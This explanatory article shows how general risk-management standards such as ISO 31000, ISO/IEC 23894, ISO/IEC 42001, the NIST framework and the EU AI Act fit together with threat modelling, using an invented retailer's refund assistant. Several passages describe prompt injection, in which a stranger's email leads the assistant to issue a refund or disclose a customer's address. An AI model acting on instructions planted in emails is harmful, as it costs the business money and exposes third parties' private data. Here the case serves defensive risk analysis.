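# Integrating general risk-management standards with technical AI threat modelling

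## What risk-management standards and threat modelling each do

Risk management is the coordinated work of directing and controlling an organisation with regard to risk. Threat modelling is a structured search for ways that a person, or an AI system acting on its own, could cause harm. Many organisations that build or use AI do both, often with different staff and documents.

The most general risk-management standard is ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote for any organisation and any type of risk. It consists of guidelines, so an organisation can follow it but cannot be certified against it. ISO confirmed this edition in 2023, but by June 2026 a third edition was in committee draft and its comment period had closed, so some of the wording may soon change. Several AI-specific documents build on ISO 31000 or can be used alongside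 it, including ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### An invented example: the refund assistant

A hypothetical online retailer can illustrate both kinds of work. It uses an AI assistant, which runs on a language model bought from a supplier, to handle its customer email. The assistant reads 40,000 emails a month, looks up the orders they concern, and issues refunds of up to $200 without anyone's approval.

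This assistant reads emails from strangers and can issue refunds of up to $200. At this volume, one $200 refund per email would cost the retailer $8 million a month, an upper bound that nobody expects it to reach. One wrongful $200 refund in every thousand emails would cost $8,000 a month.

### Two definitions of risk

ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is a deviation from what the organisation expected, and it can be good, bad or both. If the assistant wins back customers the retailer had given up on, that is an effect of uncertainty, as is a payment to a fraudster.

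Safety engineers define risk differently. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), for people who draft safety standards. It defines risk as how likely harm is, combined with how severe it would be. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The probability depends on how exposed people are to the source of harm, whether a hazardous event occurs, and how far anyone can avoid or limit the harm.

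The definitions also differ in that ISO 31000 ties risk to the organisation's own objectives. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that a faulty heater is fine to keep using. A safety engineer working from Guide 51 asks how likely the customer is to be burned, and how badly. A risk manager working from ISO 31000 asks how the burn would affect the retailer's objectives, which may include customer safety or may be limited to sales and legal costs. ISO does ask organisations to consider their obligations and stakeholders' views when they set limits. Still, a retailer that insures itself against injury claims has dealt with its risk in the ISO 31000 sense, even though the customer is just as likely to be burned.

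Guide 51's safety definition is narrower in another way. If the assistant refuses a customer's valid claim, or treats a customer worse for writing in poor English, the customer has suffered no injury and, on most readings, no damage to property. Someone who uses only this definition could miss both cases.

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the guidance on AI risk management known as ISO/IEC 23894, warns about confusing the two meanings, which is a common mistake. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses both standards. It takes the stages of its analysis from ISO 31000 but gives Guide 51 priority on content, on the ground that protecting life and physical integrity comes first for the most capable AI systems. It also uses "mitigation" in place of ISO's "treatment" to exclude transferring or accepting a risk, since neither reduces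 harm. This seems sensible for a developer of such systems. But a retailer needs both definitions, and whoever records a risk has to say which one the entry uses, because a risk that is low for the company can be high for the customer.

A hazard is a potential source of harm, whether or not anyone intends the harm. ISO's vocabulary barely distinguishes a hazard from a threat. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), an identical national edition of the vocabulary standard ISO 31073, defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm" and a threat as a "potential source of danger, harm, or other undesirable outcome". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes them more clearly. Threats belong to security, where an undesirable event can affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system, and in practice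 an assessor can count a threat as one type of hazard. For AI, it helps to define a threat as a way in which someone, or an AI system acting on its own, could cause harm. An email that a fraudster writes to talk the assistant into a refund is a threat, while the assistant's tendency to misread sarcastic complaints is a hazard that involves no threat.

A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk, such as the retailer's $200 refund limit. ISO cautions that controls may not have the effect people intended or assumed. The limit, for example, caps the size of each refund but not the number a customer can request. Residual risk is the risk that remains once controls are in place. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards, it can include risk that nobody has identified, so the residual figure in a company's records is at best an estimate of the residual risk the company has identified.

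### The ISO 31000 process, step by step

ISO presents the process as a sequence but notes that people repeat it in practice. It starts with scope, context and criteria. The scope defines what the exercise covers and excludes, which methods people will use and which records they will keep. The exercise may cover a whole company, a programme or a single system. The context is the environment of that activity, including external factors such as the law, contracts and customers' expectations, and internal factors such as strategy, culture, data and skills.

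Risk criteria are limits, set in advance, for judging whether a risk is acceptable. The organisation specifies how much risk it may take and of what type, how to measure likelihood and consequences, how to deal with combinations of risks, and how much risk it can bear. ISO wants organisations to set these criteria at the beginning, then review them and change them where necessary. Setting the limit first matters because a manager who has already seen the estimate can always set the limit just above it.

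The next step is identification, which means finding, recognising and describing risks, including those whose sources the organisation doesn't control. For the retailer, those sources include the supplier's model. ISO 31000 lists things to consider at this stage, such as causes and events, vulnerabilities, the value of assets, gaps in knowledge, and the biases of the people taking part, but it prescribes no technique for finding them. Its only bibliography entry is IEC 31010, the companion standard on assessment techniques.

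Analysts try to understand each risk and, where appropriate, assign it a level, in words, numbers or both. They consider its likelihood, the size and nature of its consequences, how well existing controls work, and how confident they can be in the answer. ISO concedes that highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify, which is a particular problem when the consequences are severe, and it recommends combining techniques. It also asks analysts to document their assumptions, exclusions and disagreements and report them to the decision-maker. The figure of $8,000 a month for the refund assistant is a crude analysis. It depends entirely on the rate of one wrongful refund per thousand emails, and an honest analyst would tell the decision-maker that nobody has measured that rate.

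Evaluation means comparing that result with the criteria. The organisation may then do nothing further, consider options for treatment, analyse the risk more closely, maintain its existing controls, or reconsider its objectives. People easily forget the last option. For example, a retailer that has promised refunds within a minute may find no acceptable way to keep that promise and have to withdraw it.

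ISO defines risk assessment as risk identification, analysis and evaluation. Khlaaf complains that people confuse assessment, a method for identifying, evaluating and reporting a system's risks, with risk management, which is continuous and covers all of an organisation's risks. A company can commission an excellent assessment of its assistant without managing the risks found.

Treatment is a loop. The organisation chooses an option, carries it out, checks whether it worked, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if it is not, treats the risk again. ISO offers seven options, which an organisation can combine. For the refund assistant they could look like this:

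| Option in ISO 31000 | Possible form for the refund assistant |
|---|---|
| Avoid the risk | Leave all refunds to staff |
| Take or increase the risk to pursue an opportunity | Raise the limit above $200 so that more customers get their money at once |
| Remove the source of the risk | Replace free-text refund requests with a form of fixed choices |
| Change the likelihood | Check the delivery record before any payment goes out |
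| Change the consequences | Lower the limit to $50 |
| Share the risk | Buy fraud insurance, or agree with the supplier who pays for which failures |
| Retain the risk | Decide knowingly to absorb a certain sum in wrongful refunds |

ISO asks the organisation to weigh the benefits of each option against its cost, effort and disadvantages, and says the justification should also cover obligations and stakeholders' views. It does not rank the options, whereas ISO/IEC Guide 51 sets an order. Designers first change the design itself, then add guards and protective devices, and finally rely on information for the user, because experience shows that even good guards can fail and that users may not follow instructions.

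A treatment can also fail or create a new risk. ISO therefore asks for a plan that records why the organisation chose the treatment, who approves it, who carries it out, what resources it needs, how to measure its performance and when each action is due. If no treatment changes the risk enough, the organisation records the risk and keeps it under review.

Three other activities accompany every step. Communication and consultation involve people with different expertise and people affected by the risk. In ISO's sense, consulting them means getting feedback that can shape the decision. Monitoring and review check whether the process still works and its results are still valid. Recording and reporting get the results to the people who have to act on them. Top management should also name risk owners, who have both the accountability and the authority to manage a risk. A risk owner for the refund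 assistant therefore needs the authority to lower the limit or switch the assistant off.

### The four questions of threat modelling

Threat modelling in its older sense comes from software security, where Microsoft staff did much of the early work from about 1999. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines it under *What is threat modeling?* as analysing representations of a system to highlight concerns about its security and privacy. Much current practice follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a security consultant formerly at Microsoft, refined between 2006 and 2014. His *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024) explains the wording of each question.

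Teams answer "What are we working on?" with a picture of the system. This is often a data flow diagram, which shows where information comes from, which components handle it and where it goes, but other kinds of drawing also work. For the refund assistant, the diagram would include the mailbox, the supplier's model, the order database and the payment service. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" is broader and invites a team to reopen everything that already exists, where changes are expensive. The "we" also matters because each team models the part it can change.

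As Shostack acknowledges, following that last piece of advice can lead separate teams to miss threats that arise only when the parts interact. AI assistants are very vulnerable to such threats. If a fraudster's email gets an assistant to order a refund, the team that runs the mailbox sees ordinary text and the payments team sees an ordinary refund order. Only someone who traces the email through to the refund can see the problem.

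Shostack keeps the question "What can go wrong?" deliberately loose so that people without security training can take part, and to avoid arguments over what counts as a threat. Security specialists can answer it with aids such as STRIDE, a checklist of types of attack.

Threat modelling leads into risk management when the team asks, "What are we going to do about it?" The team can mitigate, eliminate, accept or transfer each risk, much as in ISO's list of treatments. The question is intentionally in the future tense, because threat modelling may be over once the team has found the problems and is tracking them, and the repairs are part of ordinary development. A team can also decide to leave something out. Shostack's example is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents, which the company never uses again but then has to protect.

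The question "Did we do a good job?" began as a mechanical check of whether there was a diagram and whether the team had found threats, filed them as bugs and fixed them. Shostack has since widened it to include whether the participants would do the exercise again, and whether outside testers and incident reports reveal fewer or milder problems over time. The Threat Modeling Manifesto uses the wording "good enough", which Shostack finds helpful for beginners but hard to apply, since nobody can easily say what good enough would be. Most of these checks concern the quality of the exercise. Later findings and incidents come closer to measuring whether the system is safer, but their number can fall simply because testers looked less hard.

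### Threats to a system and threats from it

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, use the term "threat modelling" for a different kind of analysis. *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of these developers, describes it as a method adapted from cybersecurity and national security for anticipating how "various threat actors might leverage frontier AI to achieve harmful outcomes". The analyst starts with broad catastrophic scenarios, narrows them to specific outcomes that a model might help an adversary achieve, and maps the pathways from the model to those outcomes. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that several firms have made threat modelling of AI-enabled cyberattacks part of their risk management, and use it to develop targeted tests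 of their models and choose safeguards against misuse.

Threat modelling in the cybersecurity sense aims to protect the system and starts from a diagram of it, whereas in the frontier sense it aims to protect other people and starts from what could happen to them. The same text sometimes uses the term in both senses within a few lines. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines threat modelling in a table as a way of identifying threats and vulnerabilities "to a system", but its example is of developers anticipating misuse of their models, which is a threat from the system.

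Khlaaf argued in 2023 that this borrowing from security was a mistake. On this view, security protects a system from its surroundings and safety protects the surroundings from the system, so safety engineering is the right source of methods for assessing the harm an AI model may do. The argument is strong against a team that applies a security checklist unchanged to harms such as biased output. It is weaker against the method that the Frontier Model Forum describes, which keeps the adversary but looks at harm to people outside the system. The objection still holds in part because both versions assume an adversary. A search built around threat actors will miss harm that a system does when nobody intends any. It may also miss harm from an AI system acting on its own, which counts as a threat from the system even though no person directs it.

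The two searches can also cover the same event. If a stranger persuades the refund assistant to reveal another customer's home address, the attack on the retailer's system also endangers someone who never wrote to the assistant. Khlaaf allows for such cases and suggests making security threat modelling part of a larger safety assessment. Readers should check which direction someone else's threat model covers before relying on it, because a thorough study of how attackers could break into a system may not cover how the system could harm others.

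### Why each needs the other

The four questions overlap with much of the ISO 31000 process. "What are we working on?" matches scope, "What can go wrong?" matches identification, "What are we going to do about it?" matches treatment, and "Did we do a good job?" matches monitoring and review. None of them matches risk criteria or evaluation, so a team can answer all four without learning how much loss the company is prepared to accept, or who may decide to accept it. ISO 31000 provides for an owner, a limit and a decision, but it doesn't explain that a language model can treat a sentence in a customer's email as an instruction from the retailer. That knowledge comes from a threat model. Shostack observes that executives may not know which technical details lie behind the problems they worry about, while technical staff may struggle to express what a flaw would mean for the business. If the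 retailer's engineers worked alone, "email can trigger refund" would stay in a list of bugs, and no one would have to decide whether $8,000 a month is too much. Risk managers without the engineers' help would assign an owner, a limit and a review date to "AI assistant: medium", an entry too vague to identify the flaw.

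## Choosing the frameworks and mapping one to another

ISO 31000 has no guidance specific to AI, so an organisation can use ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC 42001 or the NIST AI Risk Management Framework for that. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act may also apply if the organisation offers AI systems in the European Union.

| Document | What it asks for | Of whom | Legal force | Threat modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
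| ISO/IEC 23894 (February 2023) | The ISO 31000 process, with added guidance for AI | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Voluntary guidance, no certification | No clause heading names it, but the clauses on risk identification leave room for it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023) | A management system for AI, including risk and impact assessments | Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI | Voluntary, but outside bodies certify against it and contracts can demand the certificate | Risk assessment is compulsory for certification; the organisation chooses the method |
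| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (January 2023) and Generative AI Profile (July 2024) | Outcomes under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage | Any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI | Voluntary, no certification | The Profile suggests it without prescribing a method |
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (2024) | A documented risk management process for each high-risk AI system | Providers of high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028, with fines | Not named, but providers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse |

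### What the documents contain

ISO/IEC 23894 is the closest to ISO 31000. It keeps the clause structure of the 2018 edition, with principles in Clause 4, the framework (leadership, design, evaluation and so on) in Clause 5 and the process in Clause 6. The numbers match down to individual steps, so risk treatment is clause 6.5 in both standards. ISO/IEC 23894 adds sub-clauses where it has more detail. For example, it splits risk identification, a single clause in ISO 31000, into sub-clauses for assets, risk sources, events, controls and consequences. Its annexes list common objectives and sources of risk for AI, and give an example of how the process fits the life cycle of an AI system.

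ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares it with the NIST framework and the AI Act. Clauses 4 to 10 of the standard follow the same cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting as ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. The organisation must assess its AI risks and any serious effects a system could have on individuals, groups or society. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. A certificate typically lasts three years, with an audit every year. The auditor checks whether the retailer has a process for finding risks and follows it, not whether a fraudster's email can trigger a refund.

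The NIST framework groups outcomes under four functions. Govern covers culture, roles and policy. Under Map, the organisation establishes the context and identifies risks. It then assesses and tracks them under Measure, and prioritises and acts on them under Manage. The Generative AI Profile applies this scheme to systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers twelve areas of risk and lists more than two hundred suggested actions. One of them is to use threat modelling to anticipate the risks of such systems, but the profile does not explain how to do so.

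Article 9 of the AI Act is narrower and stricter. It applies only to providers of "high-risk" AI systems. Providers are broadly the companies that develop a system and put it on the market or into service under their own name. "High-risk" is a legal category that covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. As adopted in 2024, Article 9 requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must estimate and evaluate these risks for both the intended use and foreseeable misuse, and keep doing so throughout the system's life. It must also test the system before sale against measures set in advance, and reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level. As in ISO/IEC Guide 51, design changes come first and information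 for users comes last. Attacks on the system itself, such as tampering with its training data, fall mainly under Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, so a provider will probably need its threat model for both articles.

The retailer's choice starts with the law. Annex III does not list refunds, so Article 9 should not apply to the assistant, although the Act's lighter duties to tell people they are dealing with AI may apply. If the retailer also built a tool to score customers' creditworthiness before offering them instalments, Article 9 would apply to that tool. The choice also depends on whether anyone wants a certificate. A retailer that sells only to the public may have little use for one, whereas a software company may lose contracts without it. As a risk method, ISO/IEC 23894 suits a company that already works with ISO 31000, and the NIST framework suits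 one whose customers or regulators use NIST's terms.

### Where the documents stand in late 2026

Two of the four frameworks are changing. A notice on the web page of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* says that the agency is revising version 1.0. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. As of March 2026, NIST had not published version 1.1 and the framework's four functions were set to remain, according to RiskTemplate's blog post *NIST AI RMF 1.1*. If they do remain, mappings that refer only to the functions will still be valid after the revision, but more detailed ones will need checking.

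NIST has also changed its vocabulary. Some US agency documents of late 2026 use "super intelligence", or SI, simply to mean AI. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last updated on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework by its old name, but under a new heading. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on "agentic SI systems", with comments due by 18 December. The taxonomy is separate from the risk framework, and anyone who searches for new NIST guidance only under "AI" could miss it.

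The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act and postponed some of its duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its recitals cite, among other reasons, delays in preparing the technical standards that providers were supposed to rely on. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists risk management among the postponed duties. The start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National Law Review warns companies not to read this as a general pause, since other parts of the Act already apply.

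Article 9(10) of the EU AI Act allows a provider that already has to manage risks under another EU law, such as a medical device maker, to combine that process with the one the Act requires. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists guidelines on this paragraph among those the European Commission will issue. Until they appear, such providers have little official advice on how to combine the two processes.

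The ISO standards are changing less, though the coming third edition of ISO 31000 could create some work. If ISO renumbers the clauses in that edition, the clauses in ISO/IEC 23894 will no longer match them until that standard is revised too.

### One row of a crosswalk, from end to end

A crosswalk is a table that matches the clauses of one framework to those of another. NIST has published one that matches the four functions of its AI Risk Management Framework to the clauses of ISO/IEC 23894. One row, for example, covers Map, the function of recognising context and identifying risks. Because ISO/IEC 23894 mirrors ISO 31000, a user can extend this row to ISO 31000 and then fill it in for the refund assistant.

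| Clause of ISO/IEC 23894 that NIST matches to Map | Clause of ISO 31000 | What the retailer might record |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4.1 Understanding the organisation and its context | 5.4.1 | An online shop that depends on a supplier's model |
| 6.3.2 Defining the scope | 6.3.2 | The assistant, mailbox, order database and payment service |
| 6.3.3 External and internal context | 6.3.3 | Consumer law, the supplier's contract, the skills of its own staff |
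| 6.3.4 Defining risk criteria | 6.3.4 | The most it will accept in wrongful refunds each month |
| 6.4.2.2 Assets and their value | 6.4.2 | Refund money and customers' addresses |
| 6.4.2.3 Risk sources | 6.4.2 | A model that can mistake a sentence in an email for an instruction |
| 6.4.2.4 Potential events and outcomes | 6.4.2 | A stranger's email triggers a refund |
| 6.4.2.6 Consequences | 6.4.2 | A loss of up to $200 each time |
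| 6.4.3 Risk analysis | 6.4.3 | $8,000 a month, if one email in a thousand succeeds |
| 6.7 Recording and reporting | 6.7 | An entry that goes to the manager who has to decide |

The row works well as an index and shows where a threat model belongs, because engineers would find the entries for risk sources and events by tracing an email through the system. Mapping NIST's framework directly to ISO 31000 loses that detail.

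But the Map row omits clause 6.4.2.5, on identifying existing controls, which NIST matches to Measure. The analysis clause is in the Map row, and analysts need to know the controls before they can estimate a likelihood. A team that finished everything under Map before starting Measure would be estimating losses without having listed the existing checks between an email and a payment.

The crosswalk also has overlaps, with the clauses on risk criteria, assessing consequences and assessing likelihood appearing under both Map and Measure. If the retailer gives Map to the product team and Measure to the testers, each could reasonably assume that the other will set the limit on losses. The crosswalk doesn't resolve this because it matches clauses to whole functions rather than to the framework's 72 more specific outcomes, so someone has to decide which team does what.

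NIST also lists one clause with no match, clause 6.2 on communication and consultation. The NIST framework still covers consultation. Its Govern function includes engagement with people outside the team, and the crosswalk matches Govern to clause 5.4.5, on establishing communication and consultation. An empty cell can mean that the other document omits a topic, or only that the people who made the table found no neat equivalent.

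Nearly everything else in Clauses 5 and 6 has a match, so a company gains little by running both methods in full. It takes less work to run one and use the crosswalk to answer questions from people who know the other.

### Three tiers and what passes between them

Practitioners often propose arranging the documents in three tiers: a management system such as ISO/IEC 42001 at the top, a risk method such as the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 23894 in the middle, and a threat-modelling tool at the bottom. Dhiman recommends the upper two, with ISO/IEC 42001 as the container and the NIST functions as the risk method. Dhiman's third element is the AI Act, as a "binding floor", and threat modelling has no tier. This leaves open how an organisation finds the technical risks that the other documents require it to manage. A system like the refund assistant needs threat modelling whether or not the Act applies.

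The information that passes between the tiers matters most. At the top, the retailer's management decides that the assistant is in scope, names the head of customer service as the risk owner, and sets a limit on monthly losses. The people who run the risk method turn these decisions into a question that engineers can answer: how could an outsider make the assistant pay out money, and how often might that happen? They also specify the form of the answer so that it can be compared with the limit.

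For each threat, the engineers then send back a description of the path from the email to the payment, what an attacker would need, which controls lie on the path, and what they could not establish. The risk team uses this to estimate the loss and compare it with the limit. Management receives a decision to make and a record that an auditor can check later. If the engineers discover that the assistant can also change delivery addresses, which nobody had mentioned, they must report it to both the risk team and management because it changes the scope.

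Information can get lost on its way down or up the tiers. A statement like "We have a low appetite for AI risk" gives engineers nothing to test against. On the way up, a one-word rating can leave out the detail the risk owner needs to fix the problem. A company can have a document for each of the three tiers and still pass almost no information between them. To check whether the tiers are connected, a reviewer could try to trace one threat up to a decision and one limit down to a test.

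To keep the links intact, Dhiman proposes a single register of controls, in which each entry cites the clauses the control serves and the evidence that it exists. The register is meant to spare companies from keeping separate inventories and risk registers for certification, internal risk work and legal compliance. This seems a sensible way to save effort, but Dhiman acknowledges that the scheme is conceptual and that no field study has tested it. The two worked examples, a medical system and a credit-scoring system, are illustrations. How much duplication the register would remove, or how many gaps it would reveal, is still unknown.

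### Where matched clauses are not equivalent

The main danger of a crosswalk is that people assume meeting a requirement in one framework satisfies the matching requirement in another. Dhiman argues that the AI Act, the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 differ in legal status, in what they govern and in what they count as risk, and that matching their clauses cannot remove these differences. The comparison places Article 9 of the AI Act, NIST's Map and Measure functions, and clause 6.1 of ISO/IEC 42001 in one row, under risk and impact assessment. The retailer's hypothetical credit-scoring tool shows what can go wrong if someone treats the entries in that row as equivalent.

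If the retailer has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, it shows that the retailer's management system meets that standard, not that the scoring tool meets Article 9, and a regulator has no duty to accept it as proof. Dhiman calls confusing the two "a category error with liability consequences". Under the AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give that presumption. The late preparation of the harmonised standards helped to delay the Act.

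The certificate also has the wrong scope for Article 9, because ISO/IEC 42001 governs an organisation and Article 9 governs a particular system. If the retailer uses five AI systems, one well-run process may satisfy the certification auditor for all five. Article 9 would still require the provider of the scoring tool to show what risks it had found in that tool and what it had done about them. Similarly, an excellent file on the scoring tool proves little about how the retailer manages the other four systems. Dhiman therefore describes the mapping as many-to-many, since the same piece of work may have to appear both as a company-wide control and as a record for one system.

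The difference over risk is harder to define. The Act classes a system as high-risk if its purpose is on a list, even if the provider's measurements suggest little remaining harm. A user of the NIST framework assesses risk in context and could rate the same system as low-risk. Dhiman advises recording both results, never averaging them, and never letting a good measurement override the legal category. This is sound advice because one result is a legal classification and the other is an assessment of risk in context.

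Still, the contrast between a legal list and measured risk is weaker for Article 9 than for the Act as a whole. The list decides whether Article 9 applies, but a provider it applies to must estimate and evaluate risks much as a user of the NIST framework would. The more important difference is then whose losses count. The Act uses the safety engineers' definition of risk, and Article 9 focuses on people's health, safety and fundamental rights. If the scoring tool wrongly turns down reliable customers in one district, the retailer loses a few sales, which a risk assessment based on the retailer's objectives might rate as minor. Under Article 9, the unfair treatment of those customers is itself the risk. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 should also cover this treatment, but a crosswalk that matches Article 9 only to the standard's risk assessment would point the reader to the wrong record.

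One record can sometimes serve several frameworks, as Dhiman proposes for the medical example, but the team has to write it to meet the most demanding requirement on each point. For the scoring tool, the record would have to be specific to that system, cover harm to applicants as well as to the retailer, and identify the legal category that applies. A record that the retailer wrote for its certificate and later labelled "Article 9" is unlikely to meet all three requirements.

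### Standards written for narrow systems

Critics also object that the AI standards were written largely with narrow systems in mind, where a company trains a model for one task, on data it knows, and watches for errors as conditions change. The NIST framework and both ISO/IEC standards appeared in 2023, and much of the drafting took place before chatbots built on general-purpose models came into wide use. The AI Act's high-risk rules have a similar starting point, because they classify a system by its intended purpose.

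The refund assistant does not fit that description well. Its purpose is narrow, but the model inside it can translate, write code and follow instructions in whatever text it reads. The retailer does not know what data the supplier trained the model on, and the supplier may not know that the retailer has connected it to a payment service. A team that considers only the intended purpose, answering customers, may never ask what else a persuasive email could get the model to do.

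The organisations behind these documents have partly responded. NIST added the Generative AI Profile in 2024, and the AI Act has separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which a Code of Practice sets out in more detail. NIST has also drafted a Cyber AI Profile that builds on its AI framework and its Cybersecurity Framework, according to National Law Review. Dhiman nevertheless concludes that all three instruments compared only partly cover general-purpose systems and agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own through other software.

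The objection is strongest against lists of risk sources and controls, which go out of date as systems change. It is weaker against the process, because naming an owner, setting a limit and reviewing the results are useful whatever kind of model a company runs. The retailer therefore has a reason to keep the process but take its list of possible attacks from a newer source than a standard published in 2023.

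### What audits of the frameworks have found

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how much the frameworks leave out. It audits three documents line by line: the NIST framework, using its companion Playbook of suggested actions; a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's data protection regulator; and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers first read the documents independently and recorded a "security concern" wherever following a recommendation as written could weaken security or expose sensitive data. They then rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4.

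The audit produced 136 concerns, of which 78 were about the NIST document, 30 about the UK toolkit and 28 about ALTAI. Agreement among the researchers was high. They then asked four industry experts to review only a selection, weighted towards the most serious concerns, to keep the survey to about an hour or two. A concern passed if at least three of the experts supported it.

The figure readers are most likely to see from this paper is that the NIST framework "leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed". The paper counts a concern as unaddressed if the auditors rated it high or extremely high, then divides the number of those concerns by all the concerns they recorded for that document. The result is not a failure rate, since nobody attacked a system or observed a company using the framework. If the auditors had recorded another fifty minor concerns about the NIST document, the percentage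 would have fallen without any change in the document.

The number is also hard to reproduce. The text reports 19 extremely high and 30 high concerns for NIST, which is 49 out of 78, or 62.8%. The same calculation gives 63.3% for the UK toolkit and 60.7% for ALTAI, but the published figures are 80% and 75%. The three documents have almost the same percentage when calculated this way, so the published ranking is not a good reason to prefer one to another.

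The individual concerns are more informative than the percentages. For example, the auditors object that the NIST document leaves "acceptable limits" undefined, so organisations could interpret the term very differently. A risk manager might reply that this is deliberate, because NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. Both have a point, because an organisation can solve the problem by setting its own limit, but not by copying the phrase into its policy.

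Madhavan and colleagues write that the UK toolkit and ALTAI were designed to protect rights or promote trustworthy AI, and that they are not accusing any of the frameworks of failing at its original mission. They object to organisations using such documents as security guides and assuming that compliance brings protection. The audit supports that narrower claim reasonably well. It is a good argument for putting a threat model underneath a general framework, but it gives no estimate of how many attacks the threat model would stop.

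*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) rates how well five frameworks cover ten causes of failure. The frameworks are the NIST AI framework, ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, ISO/IEC 27001 and COBIT, a framework for governing information technology. The paper rates all five "None" for shadow AI, which is staff use of AI tools that their employer has not approved. It cites a 2025 survey by the security company UpGuard in which over 80% of workers used unapproved AI tools and 38% had shared confidential work data with AI platforms.

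The ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and the paper contains at least one error about the frameworks: it lists an "Explain" function that NIST's does not have. The rating of "None" may also be too low. Under the NIST framework, organisations should keep an inventory of their AI systems, and ISO/IEC 27001 has a control on the acceptable use of information. A company could extend either to cover unapproved tools, but it would have to think of doing so, and an inventory contains only the systems that someone has reported.

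The retailer could easily have this problem. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint, with name and address, into a free chatbot for help with a reply, the data leaves the company without passing through the refund assistant. The engineers' threat model will not include this, because their diagram shows only the systems they know about. A crosswalk will not reveal it either if both frameworks have the same omission. To find out, the retailer would have to ask its staff which tools they use, preferably without threatening punishment.

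## Setting the scope and the limits of acceptable risk

Before engineers look for threats, managers have to decide what the engineers will examine and how much harm the organisation will accept. For the refund assistant, they must decide where the system ends, which uses and misuses to consider, whose losses to count, and how large those losses may be. They need the engineers' help to describe the system correctly.

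### Where the system ends

A supplier trained the assistant's model, a payment company moves the money, and the retailer wrote the instructions and holds the order records. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation determines its own role, such as producer, provider or customer of AI. The retailer is a customer of the model's supplier and a provider to its own shoppers. Ziosi and colleagues observe that general-purpose models blur these roles because companies adapt and reuse the models across sectors. They also find little guidance on where to draw the boundary of a system built from several vendors' parts. Some security agencies have proposed an "AI bill of materials", a list of a system's components, but there is still no standard way to list dependencies or to say who is responsible where two parts meet.

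A workable rule is to include everything that can affect the outcome, whoever owns it. A customer's email passes through the supplier's model before a refund is issued, so the model is in scope even though the retailer cannot inspect it. The scope statement can then separate the parts the retailer can change from those it can only ask about. For the model, it should record what the retailer relies on the supplier to do and how the retailer would learn of a change, because earlier tests no longer describe the system once the supplier replaces the model.

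The boundary can also be too wide. The retailer could spend months asking how the supplier collected its training data and learn nothing that would change a decision about refunds. It can leave that question out if it records the exclusion and the reason.

### Which uses and whose losses count

The retailer intends the assistant to answer customers and pay valid claims, but people will also use it in other ways. Some will invent missing parcels, some will write emails that look like instructions from the retailer, and some will ask whether a damaged heater is safe. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) makes identifying such unintended uses and misuses its first recommendation for users of the NIST framework. Three years later, Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations still do not list misuse scenarios systematically.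 This is difficult partly because a general-purpose model's capabilities depend on the wording of the request and the tools connected to the model. A retailer can at least ask what a stranger could attempt with only an email address.

An AI system can harm people who don't use it. ISO/IEC 23894 includes suppliers, affected communities and society at large among the parties to consider. For self-driving cars, an IEEE standard extends the list to pedestrians, taxi unions and parking enforcers. The refund assistant needs a shorter list, but it should include people whose addresses are in the retailer's order database only because someone sent them a present.

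The two definitions of risk lead to different limits. Suppose the assistant gives a customer's new address to a violent former partner, and the mistake costs the retailer $50 in staff time and a goodwill voucher. If the only limit is $5,000 a month in company losses, the retailer could make this mistake a hundred times a month and stay within it. A limit based on harm to people would not allow that. No way of converting harm to people into money will satisfy everyone, so the retailer needs a separate limit for each.

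### Capacity, reasonable practicability and ceilings

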